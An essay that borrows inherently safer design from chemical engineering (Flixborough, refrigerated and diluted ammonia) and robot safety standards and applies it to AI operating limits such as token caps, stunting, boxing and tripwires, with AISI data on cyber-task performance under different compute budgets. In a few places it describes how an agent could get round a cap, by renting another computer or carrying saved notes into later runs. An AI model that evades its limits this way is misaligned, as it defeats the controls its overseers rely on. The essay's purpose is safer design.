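# Making AI systems safer by running them at lower autonomy, speed and intensity

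## Milder conditions in chemical plants

Inherently safer design is an approach to engineering in which designers try to remove or reduce a danger before they add equipment to guard against it. It took shape in the chemical industry in the 1970s. One of its methods is moderation, which older texts call attenuation. Operators still handle the dangerous material, but in a less hazardous form or under less severe conditions, such as diluted, colder, or at lower pressure.

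Operators can also make an AI system's operating conditions milder by limiting how much computation it spends on a task, how fast it acts, how much it does without asking anyone, and which actions it can take. Such a limit might reduce the danger itself, as cold storage does for some chemicals, or it might only add another safeguard that can fail. Chemical engineers learned to tell these cases apart mostly after accidents.

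### Flixborough and Kletz's argument

The accident that did most to start this thinking happened at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, England, on 1 June 1974. The plant there made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, from cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. *Flixborough Disaster* (Meyer, 2021) gives the operating conditions as 155°C and 7.9 atmospheres. Cyclohexane that hot boils away in open air, so only the pressure kept it liquid.

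*Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, by the British safety regulator HSE, reports that operators found a crack in one of the plant's reactors in March 1974. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bypass pipe to keep production going, without making a drawing of the pipe or pressure-testing it. On 1 June the bypass burst, possibly because of a fire on a smaller pipe nearby, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded. The blast killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 more on the site and at least 53 people outside it. The toll would have been higher if the main office block had not been empty for the weekend.

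Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, agree that the badly engineered pipe was the main cause, so one lesson is to build better bypasses. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in why the plant held so much hot liquid. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he put it down to inefficiency, because each pass through the reactors converted only a little of the cyclohexane and most of it had to be recirculated many times. According to Flavell-While's 2012 profile, *Trevor Kletz*, the remedy that followed was to convert more on each pass so that the plant could run with a smaller stock. Murphy and Ackroyd add that keeping the cyclohexane below its normal boiling point and putting the control room farther away would also have made the same burst pipe less deadly, though they don't estimate how many lives any of these changes would have saved.

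Kletz set out the general argument in a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak" and published it the next year. According to the US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), Kletz challenged the habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material and asked whether plants needed such high temperatures and pressures. In a passage reprinted in the magazine CEP (2012), Kletz denies wanting to ban plants with large stocks and accepts that alternatives may often prove impossible. The complaint was that designers had taken whatever stock the design called for and never consciously thought about its size.

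Engineers now usually group the methods into four types. Minimising means keeping less of the hazardous material or energy in the plant. Substituting means using a safer material or reaction. Simplifying means removing needless complexity, so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes. Moderating means still using the hazardous material, but in a less dangerous form or under gentler conditions.

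*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives everyday examples of moderation. Factories handle plastic as pellets because a cloud of fine plastic powder can explode. Dynamite is nitroglycerine in an inert carrier that makes it safer to use. Moderation also applies to safety devices such as car air bags. Early air bags inflated so violently that they seriously injured or killed some small passengers in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. Later designs inflate with less energy and still protect people in a serious crash.

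Unlike the air bag, many hazardous things have no energy to spare. Hendershot writes in CEP that the property that makes a material dangerous is sometimes the one people want from it. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. A designer can keep less petrol in the plant or use better equipment, but cannot reduce its flammability and still sell it as fuel.

### Hazards and the measures against them

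In this literature, a hazard is a property of a thing, or of the conditions of its use, that can cause harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A lawn mower's spinning blade is a hazard. A metal deck around the blade lowers the risk to the user's feet without making the blade any less sharp.

Engineers divide safety measures into four kinds according to how they work:

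- An inherent measure removes the hazard or makes it smaller. A plant that replaces a flammable solvent with water no longer has a solvent that can catch fire.
- A passive safeguard works just by being there. Hendershot describes a reaction that could run out of control and reach about 8 bar (one bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere), inside a vessel built to withstand about 14.
- An active safeguard has to detect a condition and respond to it. A switch near the top of a storage tank, for instance, senses that the liquid is too high, closes the feed valve and stops the pump.
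- A procedural safeguard depends on people. A plant trains its operator to shut off the feeds and cool the reactor if the temperature passes 75°C.

Hendershot ranks them in that order for reliability, "usually (but not always)", and expects a real plant to need most or all of them.

Kletz insisted on distinguishing passive safety from inherent safety, which people easily confuse because neither needs a sensor or a switch. His example was fire insulation, which protects a vessel without anyone turning it on. But insulation can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and never put it back, and the full fire hazard then returns. Where possible, it is inherently safer to use a material that does not burn.

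Some engineers would call a strong reactor vessel inherently safer, while others call it passive, because the runaway reaction can still happen inside it. Hendershot, in CEP, thinks the label hardly matters if the design is good. That is reasonable for someone choosing a vessel, but the distinction matters if the vessel isn't strong enough, because a strong wall contains the hazard without reducing it. Murphy and Ackroyd describe a 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida that killed four people. The process normally ran at about 3.5 bar, in a vessel rated for about 41, with a relief disc set to burst at about 28. By the time a runaway reaction reached the disc's set pressure, nothing could stop it, and the vessel burst within seconds with the energy of roughly 635 kg of TNT. They argue that the vessel would have released less energy if it had vented, or even failed, at a lower pressure.

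Two tests identify inherent measures better than the labels do. The first is whether the measure is permanent. Hendershot's article in CEP describes an inherent measure as so basic to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. The second is whether the measure limits the harm in the worst case. All four kinds of measure can make a disaster less likely, but the National Research Council points out that inherent measures can also limit how severe it is. If every safeguard fails and the whole stock escapes in the worst possible weather, the maximum harm is lower when there is less of the material or it is in a milder state.

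Moderation is a borderline case of inherent safety. Murphy and Ackroyd say it does not remove the hazard and only makes harm rarer or less severe. Hendershot counts it as inherent, using a definition that includes reducing a hazard as well as eliminating it. They largely agree on the facts. Cold ammonia is as poisonous as warm ammonia, but a leak of it can do much less damage, and engineers can estimate how much less.

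### Ammonia under pressure and ammonia kept cold

Ammonia is a toxic gas at ordinary temperatures, and most of the world's supply goes into fertiliser. To store it in bulk, companies have to liquefy it, either by keeping it under pressure or by chilling it to about −33°C, where it is liquid at atmospheric pressure.

The pressures come from IIAR's *Ammonia Data Book* (2008), a reference work for refrigeration engineers. In a closed tank at 20°C, ammonia has a pressure of about 8.6 bar. The air outside is at about 1 bar, so a difference of about 7.6 bar pushes liquid out through any hole. At −33°C the ammonia is also at about 1 bar, so little more than the weight of the liquid above the hole pushes it out. A 4.5-metre depth of liquid adds only about 0.3 bar.

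The speed of a liquid leaving a hole rises with the square root of the pressure difference, because the pressure supplies the energy and energy of motion goes with the square of speed. The warm tank has about 25 times the pressure difference, so it leaks about five times as fast through the same hole. This figure is rough, since warm ammonia may start to boil on its way out, which slows the flow.

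The warm liquid also boils at once when it escapes. At 20°C it is 53.5 degrees above its boiling point in open air, and it cannot stay that hot without the pressure. The spare heat turns part of the liquid into gas until the remainder has cooled to the boiling point. Engineers call the part that boils off in this way the flash fraction:

flash fraction = heat capacity × degrees above boiling point ÷ heat of vaporisation

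Heat capacity is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, and heat of vaporisation is the heat needed to boil one kilogram away. Engineering ToolBox's *Ammonia* lists heat capacities of 4.52 to 4.75 kilojoules over roughly this temperature range, and a heat of vaporisation of 1,371 kilojoules. With a middle value of 4.6, the flash fraction is 4.6 × 53.5 ÷ 1,371, or about 0.18, so nearly a fifth of the warm liquid becomes gas almost immediately. The heat contents in the IIAR tables give the same answer. Ammonia already at its boiling point has no spare heat, so its flash fraction is about zero.

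Comparing 0.18 with 0 understates the gap, because the other four-fifths of the warm liquid can also end up in the air. *RED SQUIRREL Tests* (Dharmavaram, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes field tests in northern England in 2022 that released ammonia in both states and measured the gas downwind. The pressurised ammonia was at about 0°C, cooler than in the worked example, and roughly 88% of it was still liquid after flashing. None of that liquid fell to the ground. The sudden boiling broke it into droplets less than a quarter of a millimetre across, which the wind carried off with the gas, so nearly everything that leaked became part of the cloud.

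When cold ammonia leaks, most of it falls into a pool and boils off slowly. In *Refrigerated ammonia release in ammonia cooling station*, a worked example by the software company Gexcon, about 99.8% of the leak falls into a pool. In one of the field tests, a pool held 249 kg when the spill ended and 138 kg half an hour later. Evaporation also cooled the liquid, and the temperature at the bottom of the pool fell to about −60°C.

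Dharmavaram and colleagues spilled 344 kg of cold ammonia onto concrete in one run and 291 kg in another. At 45 metres downwind, the air held between 100 and 300 parts per million over the first hour. Ammonia can cause irreversible injury above 150 parts per million, so these spills were not harmless. In a pressurised run, they released only 92 kg, through a hole 6 mm wide. At 75 metres, the concentration exceeded the sensors' limit of about 1,100 parts per million. At 125 metres, nearly three times as far away as the cold-spill measurements, it was still between 125 and 300, even though less than a third as much ammonia had been released.

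These were small tests with only a few usable runs, in changeable weather, and the team sprayed the pressurised ammonia sideways but poured the cold ammonia into a basin. Air Products, the gas company that ran them, also said it wanted to demonstrate the advantage of cold storage. Still, the result is what one would expect from the physics. The benefit of the cold also depends partly on what the liquid lands on. When the team spilled cold ammonia onto water, close to half of it went straight into the air as a puff, and in one run the concentration 80 metres away briefly exceeded the sensors' range.

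Refrigerating chemicals can sometimes help US plants qualify for lighter accident rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises that a plant with refrigerated ammonia has a good chance of qualifying for the lightest set, even with many times the quantity at which regulation normally begins. This requires that the worst-case spill land inside a containment wall and that the public not be very close by. The EPA thinks a plant with refrigerated chlorine, a more poisonous gas, is unlikely to qualify.

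Cold storage does only moderately well on the test of permanence. A machine has to keep the ammonia cold, and people can switch it off, as they had done with the refrigeration at Bhopal in India before the 1984 disaster. But a large tank of cold liquid warms slowly, so the protection fades gradually after the refrigerator stops, whereas a sprinkler that fails to start gives no protection at all. Refrigeration seems to belong somewhere between an inherent measure and an active safeguard, because the cold itself limits how fast a leak can spread, but an active device maintains the cold.

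### Dilution, and safer with respect to what

Dilution is harder to undo. Hendershot reports that a plant using anhydrous (water-free) ammonia to neutralise acid switched to a solution of 28% ammonia in water. This reduced the distance downwind over which the vapour cloud from a leak would be hazardous by a factor of up to 10, depending on the weather and the details of the leak.

This is because water retains ammonia. Dharmavaram and colleagues saw the same effect in the tests over water, after the first puff of gas had blown away. The remaining pool was about 7% ammonia, and it gave off gas at about a tenth of the rate of the pure ammonia pools on concrete. The effect doesn't depend on a working refrigerator or valve, and nobody can turn the solution back into pure ammonia by flipping a switch.

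A 28% ammonia solution weighs about 3.6 times as much as the ammonia in it, so the plant has to store and move far more liquid to do the same job. That can shift danger elsewhere. The National Research Council discusses a similar trade-off in which a plant installs a smaller storage tank and then has to take deliveries by truck, because a railway car holds too much. Each railway car is replaced by about ten trucks, so the smaller tank makes the plant's neighbours safer but may increase the risk to people along the road.

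Hendershot concludes from cases like these that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia and other toxic or flammable substances. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, which removed the fire and poisoning hazards but turned out to damage the environment. Supercritical carbon dioxide can replace a flammable, toxic solvent, but only in equipment that runs at high temperature and pressure. The same rule applies to moderation. For example, an operator who overcools a reactor may set up a worse reaction later. Anyone who describes a design as "safer" therefore has to name the hazard and check how the change affects other hazards.

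### Some terms for AI systems

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on data. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, small units that are often a word or part of a word. Every token it reads or writes takes some computation, so the number of tokens is a convenient measure of how much computation a run uses.

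A model on its own only produces output. A tool is software that lets the output have an effect, such as a web browser, a command line (where typed instructions control a computer) or a payment system. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It writes an instruction, the software around it carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next instruction. This cycle can last for hours.

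Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. An inference budget is the most computation, usually counted in tokens, that a model may use on a task. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning budget caps only that part. Both budgets are operating limits, which make a model run less intensively without changing its weights. Switching to a weaker model would be closer to substitution.

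## Where the hazard of an AI system lies

Engineers can quantify the hazard of an ammonia tank, but there is no agreed measure for the hazard of an AI system. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the international standard for machine designers, defines a hazard only as a "potential source of harm", and it isn't obvious what that source is in an AI system.

Suppose a company sets up an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, checks them against the accounts and sends the money. Then it misreads an invoice, or someone emails it a forged one, and it starts paying the wrong people. The source of harm might be what the underlying model can do, how much of that it can do with the time and computation it gets in this job, or its access to the company's money.

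### Three accounts of the source

One account places the hazard in the trained model's stored abilities. The weights hold whatever the model learned in training, such as how to write a persuasive letter or find a flaw in software, even when no one is running it. A stored ability is like the toxicity of ammonia, which cooling does not reduce. A cap on tokens does not change the weights, and anyone who gets a copy of them can run the model without the cap. On this account, the cap is an added control. To reduce the hazard at its source, the developer would have to train a model without the dangerous ability, or the company would have to use a weaker model.

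Another account places the hazard in the model's usable ability, meaning what it can do under the conditions in which it runs. A model that could find a way into a bank's computers after ten million tokens of work might have no chance after ten thousand. On this account, the same token cap reduces the hazard at its source, as refrigeration does for ammonia.

The remaining view places the hazard in access and authority, meaning what the system can reach and what it may do there. Even a mediocre model can empty a bank account it controls. A brilliant model with no tools can only produce text, although text can do harm if it persuades someone to act. Sending a payment takes one short instruction, so a token cap hardly affects the worst single mistake. The cap might cut short a long series of bad payments, so here too it is an added control. The company would reduce this hazard at its source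 by removing the payment tool or keeping only a few hundred dollars in the agent's account.

Whether a token cap counts as moderation or as an extra safeguard depends on which account one accepts. People who have proposed weakening AI systems for safety have mostly not said which account they had in mind, and their proposals often mix the accounts.

### Stunting and artificial stupidity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about machines that greatly outperform people at almost everything. John Danaher's commentary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, describes Bostrom's four ways of limiting what such a machine can do. Developers could "box" it by restricting its contact with the world. They could arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. They could set "tripwires", tests and detectors that trigger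 a shutdown when they pick up a warning sign. Or they could "stunt" it by running it on slow hardware, giving it less memory or restricting its data.

Boxing limits access, stunting mostly limits usable ability, and tripwires are active safeguards. Bostrom warned that a machine stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little might overcome the handicap. Restricting its data is also uncertain, because facts in one field carry information about others. A machine that receives only facts about peptide chemistry might still work out a lot about the rest of the world.

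The dilemma is most serious for the kind of machine Bostrom was writing about, which is far more capable than the people who set its limits and can look for ways around them. An invoice agent doesn't need superhuman ability to be useful, and the company can choose a different limit for each job. But some of the dilemma remains, because a harmful task and a useful one may need the same ability and about the same amount of computation.

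Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, tried to specify how much an AI's abilities would have to be limited to make it safe. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as a person. "Artificial stupidity" means deliberately limiting an AI so that it does a task no better than a human would. Video game programmers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot to give the player time to react.

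For AGI, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest capping operations per second at the human brain's maximum, which one estimate puts at 10<sup>17</sup> at most. They would also add delays to match those of people, who take up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image and take longer to make more complicated choices. The brain may store as many as 10<sup>15</sup> bits, but they favour limiting the AI's storage to about 10<sup>7</sup>, which Alan Turing thought might be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. They consider anything above 10 Gb unsafe because the system could then store nearly the whole text of Wikipedia.

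The storage limit would rule out today's large language models altogether, because their weights take up many times that much space. Another of their suggestions was to build in human biases. An AI with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, would presumably fail to plan a takeover, but it would also plan its ordinary work badly. They do advise caution with the biases.

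Their reasons for doubting their own speed limits are more useful. The brain evolved for particular tasks, and a better-organized program might achieve more with the same number of operations, so a system held to human speed might still think better than any human. It might also buy more computing power online. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter article, repeats that a cap on operations is not enough by itself.

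An agent's usable ability depends on what it can access. An agent with a command line and a payment card may be able to rent another computer and continue there, in which case a cap on computation limits only the original machine. Such a cap can therefore count as source reduction only if the agent, like refrigerated ammonia, has no way to change the conditions in which it is kept.

### Inherently safe design in machine learning

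Other researchers took the idea directly from engineering. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, illustrate inherently safe design with an airship. Filling it with a gas that doesn't burn excludes the hazard, while filling it with hydrogen and installing equipment to prevent ignition only controls it.

Varshney and Alemzadeh were writing about models that make predictions, such as who will repay a loan. In such a model, the counterpart of hydrogen is a pattern learned from the training data that is false or harmful in real use. They suggest two ways to keep such patterns out. Developers can insist on models simple enough for people to read, so that someone can spot a bad rule and remove it. Developers can also restrict the inputs to things that cause the outcome. Either method may reduce accuracy on the usual tests.

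Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count training a complicated model and explaining it afterwards as inherently safe design. The explanation isn't the rule the model uses to make its predictions, so correcting the explanation may leave that rule unchanged.

This is a version of the stored-ability account, with a faulty rule in place of a dangerous skill. Running a loan model more slowly would only make it produce the same bad decisions at a lower rate. The remedy suits a model with a few dozen inputs, but nobody can yet inspect the weights of a large language model and remove the bad rules. Developers of agents built on such models therefore can't use this form of inherently safe design, which is one reason to ask how much they can achieve by changing the operating conditions.

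### The system-safety objection

Some safety researchers think the hazard lies in the whole system a model is part of, not in the model alone. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that technical choices about a model or algorithm can never make an AI system safe by themselves. Dobbe builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which studies accidents as products of whole systems of machines, people and organisations. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case outside conditions. By that definition, a model that can send payments without anyone checking them may well be a hazard, whereas a model stored on a disk is not.

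One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts where crime will happen. If the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will go on making more arrests there, and the records of those arrests become training data for the next model. The developers can adjust the model until its predictions pass a statistical test of fairness, but this doesn't break the loop.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been concerned about bias. Running the model more slowly or with less computation would not have helped.

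These cases show that operating limits are irrelevant to some hazards, but limits may still help with others, such as the one behind a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 that Dobbe discusses. The car was driving on Autopilot and failed to detect a truck crossing the road. Dobbe suggests either redesigning the vision system to detect such a truck, or allowing its use only where its errors can't create a hazard. The second option would be an operating limit, though one based on the road and the driver as well as the software.

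Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extends the argument to general-purpose models and criticizes people in AI for confusing safety with model reliability. Kroll and colleagues add that the best option is to design a system without points of hazard, and that AI research and development neglect this. They list what people do instead, including training models to behave better, probing them for known failures, adding filters and monitoring them after release. Filters and monitors are clearly safeguards. Training is harder to classify because it changes the model's weights, but it may change what the model tends to do without removing what it can do.

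The objection seems right that limits should be judged in context. A cap of ten thousand tokens may be ample protection for an agent that summarises the news, and far too little for one that can pay invoices. But the objection goes too far if it means that the model's own abilities don't matter. Dobbe follows Leveson in advising designers to draw the system's boundary around conditions they have some control over, and different people control different conditions. A developer that publishes a model's weights has little control over anything except the abilities stored in them, since others will choose the tools and the limits. The company with the invoice agent probably can't retrain the model, but it can decide how long the agent runs and what it can reach.

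The choice of account also depends on which accident is the concern. If a thief copies the weights, the company's limits no longer apply, so stored ability matters most. If the agent goes wrong during normal work, usable ability and access matter more.

### Weak robots and slowed robots

Industrial robots make the distinction easier to see because their hazard can be measured physically. Factories traditionally kept robot arms behind fences, but a newer practice is to let robots and people share a workspace. There are two different ways to stop the robot from hurting anyone. A manufacturer can build an arm with motors too weak to injure a person, or a factory can use a strong arm with sensors and software that slow or stop it when someone comes near.

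The current standard for such machines is ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the standard now divides robots into two classes. A robot is Class I only if its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its top speed is 250 mm per second or less, and its maximum force is 50 newtons or less, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. The manufacturer must measure the arm's maximum capability, without counting any safety function that limits it. All other robots are Class II.

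The force limit comes from a University of Mainz study of how hard a machine can press on a person before it hurts. According to Ferraro and colleagues, 50 newtons is below the pain threshold for every body part in the study. The arm also has little kinetic energy. A 10 kg mass moving at 250 mm per second has about 0.3 joules (½ × 10 × 0.25²), roughly what a one-kilogram bag of flour gains by falling three centimetres.

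A strong robot can run at the same speed, 250 mm per second, which is also the reduced speed that the standard requires for Class II robots. While everything works, a strong arm at that speed may be as gentle in a collision as a weak one. But if the speed control fails, a 10 kg arm that can reach 2 metres per second could have 20 joules of kinetic energy, 64 times as much as at the reduced speed, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

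The standard requires less reliable safety functions for weaker robots, because a control failure matters less when the arm is too weak to do much harm. Engineers rate this reliability in performance levels from "a" to "e", with "e" the most reliable. Ferraro and colleagues report that Class II robots generally need level "d". One way to qualify is to show a failure probability below 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. Class I robots need only level "b", which a manufacturer can reach with a single unmonitored control channel.

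A weak robot arm can still be dangerous if someone attaches a welding torch to it. Ferraro and colleagues warn that companies using Class I robots for high-risk jobs will need more reliable safety functions than level "b". ISO makes a related point about loads, noting that a small hot metal bolt can hurt people and a large box of paper tissues can't. It has also stopped using the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. The standard in effect accepts both sides of the system-safety argument, because it classifies the arm by its own maximum strength and also requires a separate assessment of what the arm is doing and who is nearby.

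The general standard for machinery makes a similar distinction. In the 2025 draft, ISO defines inherently safe design as changing a machine's design or operating characteristics without using guards or protective devices, and its examples include limits on force, mass and speed. But ISO classes a "limiting device", which keeps a machine from exceeding a set speed, pressure or other limit, as a protective device. A speed limit is therefore inherent if the machine cannot go any faster, but a safeguard if a device holds the machine back.

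ISO has changed how it classifies software and other controls. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100* (2012), a national edition of the standard's previous version, covers control systems in its chapter on inherently safe design. The 2025 draft moves the requirements for them into the chapter on safeguarding.

That matters for AI because most operating limits are software settings. By the draft's classification, a small model resembles the arm with weak motors, and a large model with a token cap resembles the strong arm with a limiting device. This seems roughly right, but it slightly undervalues token caps, because it calls both the cap and the limiting device safeguards when they can fail in very different ways. A robot's sensor has to detect that a person is approaching and can miss one, while a token counter only has to count and stop the run at a fixed number, whether or not anything dangerous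 is happening.

### Four questions to ask of a limit

It is more informative to ask how a limit behaves than which category it belongs to. Four questions cover most of what the chemical plants and the robots have in common:

1. If every alarm and reviewer fails, is the worst outcome smaller? ISO's draft tells designers to consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even when it is unlikely. With all its safety functions dead, a Class I arm still can't push harder than 50 newtons. A strong arm whose sensors have failed can strike at full speed. For the invoice agent, the question is how much money could leave the account while nobody was watching.

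2. Must anything sense, decide or act? Each of these steps is a chance for something to go wrong, and judging a situation is harder than counting. A filter that reads the agent's emails for signs of fraud has to recognise fraud. A bank account with only $500 in it doesn't have to recognise anything.

3. Who can lift the limit, and how fast? A technician can raise a strong robot's speed by changing a setting, whereas a weak robot would need new motors. ISO asks designers to consider whether people will want to defeat a measure, for instance because it slows production or prevents a task, and warns that software gives them extra ways to do it. Bostrom likewise expected developers to lose patience with tripwires that kept interrupting their work. With AI, the system itself may belong on the list of those who can lift the limit.

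4. Which other hazard does it raise? The draft requires designers to check this each time they add a measure. To stop an AGI from improving itself, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest encrypting its source code, among other things. They admit that preventing self-improvement may be incompatible with corrigibility, which means that people can still correct the system. For example, a lock that keeps an AI from rewriting its code could also get in the way of engineers who need to repair it.

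## Capping the compute an AI agent may spend

A token cap, which stops an agent once it has used a set number of tokens, is about the simplest operating limit. How much harm it prevents depends on what counts toward the cap and how fast the model's abilities grow with more tokens.

### What the number counts

Companies that build on Anthropic's Claude models can limit computation in three ways. The max_tokens setting cuts off a single answer, including the reasoning before it, at a fixed length. The effort setting, which ranges from "low" to "max", influences how thoroughly the model works. At low effort it thinks less and makes fewer tool calls, but Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioural signal and not a strict budget. A task budget covers a whole run. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens so it can prioritise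 and finish tidily.

The task budget is only advisory, and the model may exceed it if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. A new message from the user also starts a fresh budget, even if the message is just "Continue". For now, though, the countdown still includes any earlier conversation that remains in the model's context. The max_tokens limit is firm, but it applies to each request separately, and one run can include many requests. A company that wants a firm cap on the whole run therefore needs its own software to track the total and stop the agent.

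People who test AI agents routinely cap the compute a run can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that measures what advanced models can do, working with the company Irregular, mentions caps on steps, tokens, time and money. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) limits each run to 10 hours and 5 million tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) capped the dollar cost of each run. Their software stopped any run that went over budget, and the agent was not told its budget.

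Two caps with the same number can allow different amounts of work, depending on how they count tokens. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that audits code in three requests. The task budget counts each piece of text once, for a total of 19,000 tokens. But the agent's software resends the whole conversation with every request, so counting everything sent and received would give about 36,000. The gap widens as the run gets longer. *Agent in a Bottle* addresses this by weighting tokens differently. A token the model writes counts twice as much as a new token it reads, and a token it rereads from a stored copy counts a tenth as much as a new one.

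The compute figures in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AISI, 2026) include all input and output, so a company that copied one into a task budget would get a looser cap than it expected.

### One long run or ten short ones

An agent can use ten million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of a million each. In a long attempt, it can explore, notice its mistakes and build on earlier work. Ten short attempts give it more chances to succeed by luck, but someone still has to identify which one worked.

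McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones by splitting the same total budget in different ways and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ten short attempts solved 61% and one long attempt solved 42%. On the advanced mathematics problems of FrontierMath, the figures were 65% and 62.5%, but the three newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one. For tasks that involve working inside a computer system, splitting the budget helped only when the total was at least 5 million tokens.

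In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little from run to run. A run that stops far short of that number will usually fail, and repeating it won't help much.

Many short runs are often a poor substitute for a long one, which makes a cap more effective. But this assumes that each run starts from nothing. An agent that saves its notes and half-finished work to a file may be able to continue in the next run. AISI's testers do something similar within a single run. When the conversation gets too long for the model, their software replaces the older part with a summary so the agent can continue.

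### The dose-response curve

AISI has estimated how AI agents' performance changes with the number of tokens they may use. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven sets of tasks. Each model made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens, usually far more than such tests allow. The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, then used this to estimate how it would have done under any smaller cap. These estimates are approximate because a model that knew about the smaller cap might have paced itself differently.

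In AISI's "narrow" cyber tasks, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps about as much as going from 1 to 2 million. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* also expresses the results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. AISI estimates that the most advanced models have a horizon on cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so 20 times the tokens made the horizon about seven times as long.

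The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is probably an extrapolation. The longest task in the suite in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

AISI also built a harder test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours (an earlier estimate was 14). No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no defenders, so these results don't show how the models would do against a defended one.

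### Where extra tokens buy little

Outside cybersecurity the picture is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones, averaging the gains across models:

| Task set | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
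| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in programming are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming sets by about 25%. This doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where the models got about 600 times as many tokens and hardly improved.

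AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or testing an attack. That makes a cap fairly well suited to limiting hacking, where the agent can check whether it got in. A cap would do almost nothing to prevent bad medical advice, which a model can give in one short answer.

Some evidence suggests that a cap could hinder attackers more than defenders. Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 Flash a set of hacking challenges, and it solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. When they had it investigate past break-ins using a company's security logs, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. This is weak evidence, because it covers one model and compares the two tasks over different ranges of spending. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the hacking challenges under the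 $2.10 cap, and most of its successes cost less than $0.80.

### Choosing a cap from the length of a task

Longer tasks generally take more tokens. AISI looked for the cheapest successful run on each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)<sup>b</sup>

Here k is a constant and the exponent b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7.

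AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Taken literally, this is much steeper than the fitted exponents, since a task 60 times as long would need about 1,000 times the tokens, an exponent of about 1.7. The fitted exponents are more useful for setting a cap because they describe the successful run that uses the fewest tokens, which matters more than the typical run when the aim is to prevent an agent from completing a dangerous task.

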